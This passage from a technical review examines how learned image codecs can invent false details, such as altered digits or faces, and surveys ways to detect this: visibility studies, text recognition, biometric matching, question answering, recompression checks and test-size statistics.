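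The ratings are also predictions, since nobody in the study acted on a false picture or described one incorrectly. In their comments, 11% of participants said they were unsure what "misunderstanding" meant or wanted more context.

### When the source is not in view

A viewer who can compare the reconstruction with the original can see that a purple bag has turned blue, but without the original, the blue bag looks ordinary. Hofer and Böhme found that people often detect such changes by comparison, but they did not test whether the reconstruction alone would make anyone suspicious.

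A more direct test would show one group the source and another group the reconstruction, and ask both what colour the bag is or what number is on the lens. Any difference between the groups' answers would measure how often the codec misleads people. Participants would not need to notice a change or know that one was possible.

The closest evidence on what viewers notice comes from research on edited and generated images. Hofer and Böhme report that viewers in such studies identified edited photographs with only 40% to 60% accuracy. In one comparison, people classified generated faces as real more often than genuine photographs. These results may not carry over to codecs, which usually change small details in an otherwise faithful picture. But they give little reason to expect viewers to recognise a well-made false detail without help.

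The vision-language model in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* likewise gave steady quality scores to reconstructions presented without the source image, even as their agreement with it collapsed. Yang and Mandt warn that at such low bitrates a decoder can invent large-scale structures. A viewer who has never seen the original scene may not notice even an error that large.

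Hofer and Böhme suggest that messaging apps could let ordinary users make the comparison. A recipient could request a high-quality version by zooming in or choosing "view as sent", and a sender could check what others will see with "view as received". The recipient would still need a reason to check. A label could provide one, but it would have to appear on every neurally compressed picture, because current technology cannot reliably detect individual miscompressions.

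### Measuring the smallest visible differences

Some studies measure how visible a change is by comparing the image with its source. The JPEG committee designed one such method, AIC-3, for pictures that range from good quality to exact copies. Its unit is the just noticeable difference (JND). *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) describes one JND as a difference that half of observers notice in typical viewing conditions.

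Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, explain how this relates to a test in which people must pick the more distorted of two pictures. At a difference of one JND, 75% pick correctly: the half who notice the difference, plus half of the others, who guess. The underlying model assumes that each person's impression of a picture varies randomly along a bell curve. The share of correct answers at a difference of $\Delta$ JND is then

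$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(0.674\,\Delta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 63% at half a JND and 91% at two. The unit depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the lighting, so a value of one JND has no fixed meaning without those conditions.

AIC-3 participants see triplets, each consisting of the source and two compressed versions. In a plain triplet, they switch between each version and the source and choose the one that looks more degraded, or answer "not sure". Boosted triplets make small differences easier to see by doubling the size of the pictures, doubling the difference from the source at every pixel, and alternating each version with the source every tenth of a second. A mark that is 10 levels too light becomes 20 levels too light and flickers. Participants choose the version that flickers more.

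Researchers can check viewers' consistency by repeating each triplet with left and right swapped, as in *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (2025).

A statistical model then combines both kinds of answer. For each source and codec, it assumes that distortion $d$ falls with the bitrate $r$, and that boosting changes it in a regular way:

$$d(r) = \alpha e^{-\beta r}, \qquad t(d) = \gamma_1 d + \gamma_2 d^2$$

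Here $t$ is the boosted distortion, and the model fits the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ to the participants' choices. In this way, many sensitive judgements of flicker can help estimate how visible a distortion is in ordinary viewing.

### Metrics that overrate JPEG AI

*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* applied this method to JPEG AI. The researchers compressed five pictures at ten bitrates each, from 0.3 to 1.65 bits per pixel, and collected 96,200 answers online from 459 people. Their first screening for accuracy and consistency rejected 51 of 98 batches of plain comparisons, but only 46 of 600 batches of boosted ones. Plain comparisons at this quality are evidently hard to make reliably, though some participants may have been careless.

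The researchers combined the results with earlier ones for five conventional codecs, which gave 300 compressed pictures, and compared the human scores with those from 15 full-reference metrics. Most of the metrics gave JPEG AI pictures better scores than conventionally compressed pictures that looked equally distorted to people. The best metric overall, ColorVideoVDP (CVVDP), which models human sensitivity to contrast and colour, did too. Bitrate savings calculated at equal metric scores could therefore overstate JPEG AI's advantage.

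CVVDP's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.96 for all 300 pictures but 0.84 for the 50 from JPEG AI. (A value of 1 would mean that the metric ranked the pictures in the same order as people did.) The best metric for JPEG AI alone, also at 0.96, was VMAF-neg, a version of Netflix's quality score that excludes gains from artificial enhancement such as sharpening. That may be a clue about JPEG AI's errors, but the evidence comes from only five source pictures. A good correlation within one codec also does not rule out overrating, since a metric can rank that codec's pictures correctly and still score them all too high.

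Mohammadi and colleagues tested 27 metrics on the same 300 pictures and human scores, so their results are not independent confirmation. But they separated the 115 pictures with distortion of up to one JND from the 185 with more. The table gives rank correlations for some of the metrics.

| Metric | All pictures | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
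| MS-SSIM | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| LPIPS | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| DISTS | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| CVVDP | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

DISTS did badly on the subtlest differences, and metrics that rely on trained networks generally did worse than hand-designed ones. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that most of the network-based metrics were trained without very high-quality pictures. The comparison may also have disadvantaged DISTS, because people saw only crops while the metrics scored whole pictures, and this mismatch affected DISTS more than most other metrics. Even CVVDP's predictions fell outside the expected margin of error in the human scores for 59% of the pictures.

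Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) released a larger test collection in *JPEG AIC2026*, compressing 70 source pictures with 12 codecs to produce 9,618 versions. The 36 metrics they calculated disagreed substantially, particularly on learned codecs. They have not yet collected human ratings. They used CVVDP to space the versions about 0.2 JND apart, and since CVVDP overrated JPEG AI in the earlier study, the JPEG AI versions may look more distorted than their assigned levels indicate.

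### Visible change and changed meaning

Visibility tests can offer some protection against false content. If people cannot see any flicker when a reconstruction alternates with its source, even with the differences doubled, the reconstruction is very unlikely to contain a clearly legible 6 in place of an 8, because the stroke that distinguishes the two digits would blink on and off. This protection applies only to the crop that participants see, which was 620 by 800 pixels in the JPEG AI study.

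Once a difference is visible, its JND value doesn't indicate what has changed. Redrawn gravel would probably flicker across a large area, while a changed digit would flicker in one small spot, so participants who follow the instructions should rate the gravel as more distorted.

Jenadeleh and colleagues acknowledge that learned codecs may remove small structures or invent plausible details, but a JND scale doesn't measure either separately. The JPEG AI visibility study covered bitrates at which annotators have found miscompressions in that codec's output, although the images they examined came from a version with the optional tools switched off. Nobody asked the study's participants whether any object, letter or number had changed.

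## Which tests detect invented content?

A visibility test may not show whether a letter or number has changed, but text-recognition software can check this directly. Researchers have similar tests for faces, objects and whole scenes. Each test covers only one kind of content and needs the source image or a record of what it showed. A few other checks need only the compressed file, but a false detail can often pass them.

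### Reading the text

The tester runs the same text-reading software on the source and the reconstruction and counts the single-character edits that turn one reading into the other. *VTBench* (2025), a benchmark for the image-coding networks inside picture generators, divides this count by the length of the source's text to get the character error rate:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{D_{\text{char}}(T_{\text{source}}, T_{\text{reconstruction}})}{|T_{\text{source}}|}$$

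HiFiC turned 2264-7668 into 2254-7664, changing two of the nine characters, an error rate of 22%. Such changes barely affect pixel scores. In an example from *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), changing "orange" to "orango" lowers PSNR by less than 0.5 dB but lowers a text score based on edit distance by 16.7%, because one of the six characters is wrong.

The error rate does not distinguish fabrication from omission. A codec that blanks out a ten-digit number scores 100%, and one that changes a single digit scores 10%, although the altered number is more likely to mislead someone. Testers should therefore count lost, added and substituted characters separately.

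The software also makes its own mistakes. *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) scores readings against the correct text. In one example, the software was only 48% accurate on the original picture but 100% accurate on a reconstruction at 0.008 bits per pixel, from a codec built to preserve text. Comparing the two readings would have counted the correct text as the codec's error. Having a person transcribe the source avoids this. Software that relies on context can also hide an error in the reconstruction by reading "orango" as "orange", though serial numbers provide little context.

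Text tests can reveal large differences between codecs with similar pixel fidelity. *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec whose encoder reads the small text in a picture and sends the characters and their positions along with the image. The decoder uses them to redraw the text. On 500 photographs of real-world scenes, at 0.0225 bits per pixel, the codec had a text-reading F1 score of 0.342, compared with 0.180 for ELIC, the codec it builds on. F1 combines the share of the true text that text-recognition software recovers with the share of the software's output that is correct. The two codecs had similar PSNR on another set of text-heavy photographs.

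This design has a risk similar to that of the Xerox copiers. If the encoder misreads an 8 as a 6, the decoder may draw a crisp 6. Testers should use different text-reading software from the encoder's, because the same software could make the same mistake twice.

### Matching irises, fingerprints and faces

Biometric software reduces a picture of an eye, finger or face to a short code and reports a match when two codes are similar enough. In *Trustworthy Compression?*, Bergmann, Moussa and Riess (2024) compressed 100 iris images from ten people with HiFiC, four other learned codecs and JPEG, then compared all 4,950 possible pairs for each codec and setting. Two irises matched if their codes differed by no more than 38%.

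Stronger compression lowered recall, the share of true matches that the software found. Precision, the share of reported matches that were correct, nearly always stayed at 1. The codecs therefore made irises harder to recognise but did not make one person's iris pass for another's, although ten people are too few to rule out rare false matches. At their lowest settings, some learned codecs caused more missed matches than JPEG at quality 10, even though their pictures looked much better. This comparison favours JPEG, whose files were about ten times as large.

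Compression affected fingerprints much less. With 80 prints, also from ten people, recall hardly changed except at the lowest settings of one learned codec and JPEG. Bergmann and colleagues attribute this to fingerprint ridges being coarser and straighter than the fine structure of an iris.

*Effectiveness of learning-based image codecs on fingerprint storage* (2024) reports that learned codecs preserved minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, better than JPEG 2000 at comparable file sizes. At equal image quality scores, however, they preserved minutiae slightly worse, so the score slightly overstated how much useful detail the learned codecs had kept.

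Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested face images small enough to fit in a barcode on an identity document. They compressed 112-by-112-pixel faces to at most 1,024 or 512 bytes, about 0.65 and 0.33 bits per pixel. They set face-matching software to accept one stranger in 10,000 and measured how often it rejected the right person. At 512 bytes, on a standard set of portraits, the rejection rate was 2.9% with JPEG AI and 6.0% with WebP, a common web format. For JPEG and three newer conventional formats, it ranged from 28% to 98%.

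They also tested whether ordinary quality scores could replace the matching test. At 1,024 bytes, neither PSNR nor LPIPS reliably predicted matching errors across 12 codecs. After they removed two codecs with incomplete results, PSNR predicted the errors well (rank correlation −0.82), but LPIPS still did not. At 512 bytes, every quality score they tried predicted the errors.

Hurtik and Sochor used a face matcher to train their own codec, so a good result on that matcher might only have shown that the codec had been fitted to it. They therefore repeated the test with a matcher they had not used in training. At 512 bytes, the second matcher rejected the right person 0.92% of the time with their codec, compared with 2.55% with WebP. Once developers start training on any automatic test, they need to check the results with a separate one.

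A successful match shows only that the face is still recognisable. Face matchers have to work despite changes in expression, lighting and age, so they may also accept a face with a missing birthmark or an invented scar.

### Asking questions about the picture

A person or a language model can write questions about the source and check whether they can still be answered correctly from the reconstruction. In *CoD* (2025), Jia, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to write ten multiple-choice questions for each of the 24 Kodak photographs. They compared their codec, CoD, with five others at about 0.004 bits per pixel.

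| Codec | Correct answers | CLIP similarity | Caption similarity | Viewers' quality rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoD | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.2 |
| OneDC | 71% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| PerCo | 69% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 3.3 |
| OSCAR | 66% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| DiffC | 58% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| DDCM | 48% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.6 |

With 240 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of five or six points, so the small gaps between OneDC, PerCo and OSCAR mean little. Yet the viewers rated OSCAR far below PerCo, so their ratings evidently depended on something other than how many facts had survived. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, and asking the same questions without a picture would show how many.

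CLIP similarity compares the features that CLIP extracts from the two pictures. Caption similarity compares the captions that BLIP-2 generates for them. Both are quick to compute, but a single list of features or a short caption for a whole photograph is unlikely to record a detail as small as one digit on a camera lens. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* warns that feature comparisons can miss malformed objects that are obvious to people. PerCo may have an unfair advantage on caption similarity because its files include a caption of the source.

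Questions about the source can detect missing or altered content, but not most additions. If the decoder puts a dog on an empty lawn, the questions are unlikely to mention a dog. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) includes yes-or-no questions about absent objects, which are selected at random, from the most common in the collection, or from those that often appear with the objects in the picture. A vision-language model's F1 score fell from 82.3 to 75.7 as JPEG files shrank from 0.27 to 0.19 bits per pixel. With ELIC, it fell less, from 84.8 at 0.25 bits per pixel to 82.1 at 0.06.

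Models that answer questions about images sometimes report objects that are not there, so a wrong "yes" about a decoded image does not prove that the codec added the object. Testers need to ask the same question about the source image and count only the answers that change. Even then, they can't list in advance everything a decoder might add.

Ryou and colleagues address this by generating questions from both pictures. Their model first lists the visible content, including objects, text, colours and textures, and then writes a question and a short answer for each item. For each answer $a$ to a question $q$, they compute

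$$s(I;q,a) = \ell(I;q,a) - \ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each word or word fragment of the answer, first with picture $I$ and then with no picture. A high $s$ means that the picture supports the answer.

Suppose the source image yields the question "What number is on the lens?" with the answer "8". If the model assigns that answer a probability of 90% from the source and 5% from the reconstruction, support falls by $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9$. The reconstruction yields the same question with the answer "6", which the source does not support. The final score adds the average loss of support for the source's answers to the average loss for the reconstruction's answers. It ignores answers with too little support in the image they came from, and it ignores small differences when the reconstruction's answers are checked against the source.

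On the 540 enlarged pictures described earlier, this score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of hallucination, compared with 0.28 for CLIP similarity, the best of the standard metrics. Asking the same model to rate each pair from 1 to 5 gave a correlation of 0.50. Using both directions worked better than using either alone.

This is probably the most promising automatic test for invented content in general, but it was tested on super-resolution, not on codecs. It can also miss the false digit if the model generates no question about it or misreads it. Gains and losses can cancel out in the first direction, so making some objects clearer could partly hide the loss of another.

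### Detectors built for codec errors

Tsereh and colleagues built the collection in *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* by compressing about 350,000 photographs with JPEG AI and with HM, the reference software for the HEVC video standard. Their program for finding damaged text locates writing in the source, measures how similar each compressed version is to the source in that region, and flags regions where the JPEG AI version is less similar than the HM version. Other programs check for changes in texture, edges and colour.

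The detectors are hand-written formulas, and crowd workers checked their results. Of the artefacts the workers confirmed, 26,963 (58%) involved text. The researchers then tested each detector on 50 pictures with its type of damage and 50 without. The text detector scored a damaged picture above an undamaged one 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of seven standard metrics. The two colour detectors did so 83% and 63% of the time, compared with 55% for the best standard metric.

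These detectors find visible damage better than the standard metrics do, but the check on text would not reliably confirm a clean false digit. The workers saw the two compressed versions without the source and chose the one with more distorted text, so a crisp 6 would not look distorted to them even if the source showed a different digit. The program also ignores text regions smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. A detector trained on these confirmed examples would learn to find distorted text rather than false text.

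SCLIC's annotations would be better training material because the annotators compared every reconstruction with its source. But they often disagreed about what counts as a change of meaning, and those disagreements would carry over to a detector trained on the annotations.

Ryou and colleagues trained a detector, VHA+, on scores from their question-answering method rather than on human annotations. Once trained, it needs no questions and compares pictures using one list of features for each. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.66, slightly higher than the question-answering method's. However, one list of features for a whole picture may contain little about a single digit in it.

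### Why forgery detectors are a poor substitute

Many forensic detectors of AI-generated and edited pictures may not reliably identify a codec's inventions, because they look for traces of upsampling, the step in which a network turns a coarse grid of numbers into a full-size picture. A learned codec's decoder upsamples every picture, whether or not it gets the content right.

In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024), Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues ran nine detectors of AI-generated images on genuine photographs. Before compression, the detectors wrongly labelled 0% to 30% of them as fake. After JPEG AI compression to 0.12 bits per pixel, the range was 16% to 99%, and seven of the nine mislabelled more than half of the photographs. At 1 bit per pixel, the most sensitive detector still labelled 97% as fake.

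Ordinary JPEG tended to cause the opposite error. Most detectors missed more fakes, while false alarms held steady or fell for most. The detector that labelled 99% of the genuine JPEG AI pictures as fake missed practically every fake after JPEG compression at quality 65, so its verdict depended more on the file format than on whether the picture was real.

Software that marks the edited part of a picture also became less accurate. The F1 score of one such program, TruFor, fell from 0.66 on the original files to 0.57 after JPEG AI compression to 1 bit per pixel, and to 0.37 at 0.12 bits per pixel. It missed some edited areas and marked untouched ones.

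Cannas and colleagues retrained one of the nine detectors with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training pictures. Its false alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% at 0.12 bits per pixel, and from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel. More training might reduce it further, but a detector that stopped responding to JPEG AI's traces completely would also not respond to them around a false digit. The detector is designed to determine how a picture was made, and it never compares the picture with the source.

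### Compressing the reconstruction again

A recipient without the source can compress the reconstruction with the same codec and check whether this gives the original file. If it does, the reconstruction agrees with everything the file recorded. Researchers call this property idempotence. Jiang, Katto and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Constrained Diffusion Image Compression for Operational Rate-Distortion-Perception Optimization*, write it as

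$$g_c(\tilde{x}) = \hat{x}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is an ordinary codec's reconstruction, $\tilde{x}$ is a more realistic version made from it by a diffusion model, and $g_c$ stands for compressing and decoding a picture with the ordinary codec.

A codec that stores only the average of each pair of pixels shows what this check can and cannot detect. If the source pair is 50 and 200, the file contains 125.

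| Reconstruction | Average after recompression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 200 (correct) | 125 | Pass |
| 200 and 50 (dark and light swapped) | 125 | Pass |
| 125 and 125 (blur) | 125 | Pass |
| 200 and 100 (contradicts the file) | 150 | Fail |

Compressing the decoded image again and comparing the result with the original compressed file can detect output that is inconsistent with that file, such as a 6 when the file could only have come from an 8. But if the 8 and the 6 compress to the same file, both pass, because the file lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

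Posterior sampling, which picks at random among the source images that fit the file, always passes the check but can still show the wrong digit. Passing is also less informative if the decoder uses the check as a target. Jiang and colleagues use it to guide each of the 250 steps of their diffusion model, which steers invented detail towards a form that will pass.

The same problem occurs in image restoration, where a program can confirm that a restored picture would produce the measured data. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* that a good fit does not establish that visible details match the true picture. They therefore also had people judge faithfulness, and in some tests showed them the true picture.

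### Decoding the same file several times

If a decoder starts from random noise, as CoD's does, a recipient can decode the same file several times with different seeds. If a digit is an 8 in some of the decoded images and a 6 in others, the file did not determine it. This test also works without the source, and it can reveal ambiguity that recompression hides.

The number of decodings matters. If the decoder draws a 6 with probability $p$ and an 8 otherwise, the chance that $k$ decodings all agree is

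$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

If two digits are equally likely, ten decodings all agree 0.2% of the time. If the less likely digit has a probability of 5%, they all agree 60% of the time, and the recipient needs 59 decodings for a 95% chance of seeing that digit at least once. When the source had the unlikely digit, a few decodings will usually agree on the wrong one.

Running text-recognition software on every decoding and listing the characters that change would be more useful than measuring how much each pixel varies across decodings. The pixel measurement would mostly highlight grass and gravel, where variation does no harm.

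The test cannot detect invented content if the decoder is deterministic. HiFiC's decoder always turns the same file into the same picture, so an invented digit is as stable as a real one. A diffusion decoder behaves the same way if its software fixes the seed. Even with fresh seeds, the pictures can agree because of the decoder's training rather than the information in the file. If training made the decoder draw a 6 almost every time for a file that also fits another digit, the pictures will agree even though the file doesn't determine which digit was in the original.

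Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* about using variation across samples to measure uncertainty. If the generator does not stay within the true distribution of images, low variation can make a hallucination look like a confident result.

### How large could a hallucination be?

Iagaru and colleagues also offer a way to study ambiguity without relying on the decoder's own randomness. For a given measurement, they consider the feasible set, which contains every possible source that fits it. If this set contains two sources $x$ and $x'$, then any single output $z$ satisfies

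$$\max\left(\lVert z-x\rVert,\ \lVert z-x'\rVert\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

because the two distances must together cover the gap between $x$ and $x'$. In the earlier example, the 8 and the 6 differed by 150 levels at 200 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{200 \times 150^2} = 2{,}121$. Whatever the decoder draws, it must be at least 1,061 away from one of them.

Two proven results apply to decoders whose outputs are realistic and fit the measurement. No false detail in these outputs can be larger than the worst-case kernel size, which measures how far apart two sources can be and still give the same measurement. But if the outputs lie too close together compared with the spread of the feasible set, the decoder must hallucinate small details, so nearly identical decodings can be a sign of invented detail.

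They tested their methods on MRI scans, satellite images and handwritten digits, but not on codecs. A learned codec could fit the theory if one treats rounding as a small, bounded error. Finding the feasible set would be harder. Their algorithm estimates the set's size from a sample of possible images, and a sample of ordinary photographs is unlikely to contain two that differ only in one digit, so the estimate would probably be too small. A size limit also doesn't indicate how important a false detail is.

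### Radiology and testing by task

Radiologists have long had to decide how much compression damage to accept. At a workshop in Palma de Mallorca in October 2010, the European Society of Radiology introduced the term "diagnostically acceptable irreversible compression" for the amount of lossy compression that does not harm a person's or program's ability to perform a particular diagnostic task with the image.

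Compression can be acceptable for diagnosis even when viewers can see its effects, because a visible change may be harmless for a particular diagnosis. Changes that viewers cannot see may still affect software that analyses the image. Acceptability therefore depends on the clinical question, the body part and the type of scan.

Medical bodies expressed their limits as compression ratios for a given format, usually JPEG or JPEG 2000. These limits are easy to follow but unreliable, because two programs can produce very different quality at the same file size. A ratio that is safe for JPEG would be an even less reliable guide to a generative codec, whose errors differ in kind. The society's review also concluded that it was still difficult to establish when compression carries no measurable risk of diagnostic error.

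The precedent's principle is more useful than its ratios. A codec for traffic cameras should pass a test of whether people can read number plates, and one for insurance photographs should pass a test of whether they can identify damage to cars. One group of people could answer questions using the source images, and another could answer the same questions using the reconstructions. Passing would justify using the codec only for that task and at that file size.

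### A workable protocol

No single test covers everything a codec might invent, but developers could combine them as follows.

1. Report file size, distortion and realism together, from the same files at the same setting. Otherwise a developer can take the best PSNR from one version of a codec and the best FID from another.
2. Add semantic precision, which falls when a codec invents content, and report it separately from recall, for example with the method from *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*. Testers should also score unrelated pairs of pictures to find out what counts as a chance result.
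3. Test text, faces and small objects on separate sets of pictures, using software that played no part in training the codec.
4. Decode with fresh random seeds if the decoder uses them, and score every result. Picking the best picture would hide the errors that ordinary users will receive.
5. Publish the worst cases from each test, at full size and next to their sources.
6. Have people compare reconstructions with their sources, zoom in, and record what has changed.

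Showing people the original photograph does not always change which method they prefer. When Jin and colleagues compared two ways of filling a hidden square in a photograph of a face, raters favoured the new method in 91.9% of decided cases without seeing the original photograph and in 91.1% when they could see it. But the raters were only choosing the better of two pictures, so the one they preferred could still have contained false details.

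The number of test pictures limits what a clean result can establish. If a fraction $p$ of all pictures would contain an error, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Pictures tested, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
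|---|---|
| 24 (the Kodak set) | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A codec could therefore make no errors on Kodak and still make errors in more than one picture in ten. With no errors in 300 pictures, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 1%, and a single error would raise that to about 1.6%. Few codecs are likely to do that well. The lowest rate in SCLIC was 3.2%, for a codec using more than one bit per pixel. At that rate, about ten pictures in 300 would be affected.

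The calculation assumes that the pictures are a random sample of those the codec will handle in use. Ten crops from one photograph don't count as ten independent pictures. Each category also needs its own sample, so testing for a 1% limit in each of text, faces and small objects requires 900 pictures. SCLIC's annotators took roughly five minutes per picture. At that pace, one person would need about 75 hours to check one codec at one file size.

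The result also depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If they catch only half of the pictures with false details, finding none in 300 pictures limits the true rate to about 2%. Testers can estimate the share caught by mixing in pictures with known false details and counting how many the checkers report.
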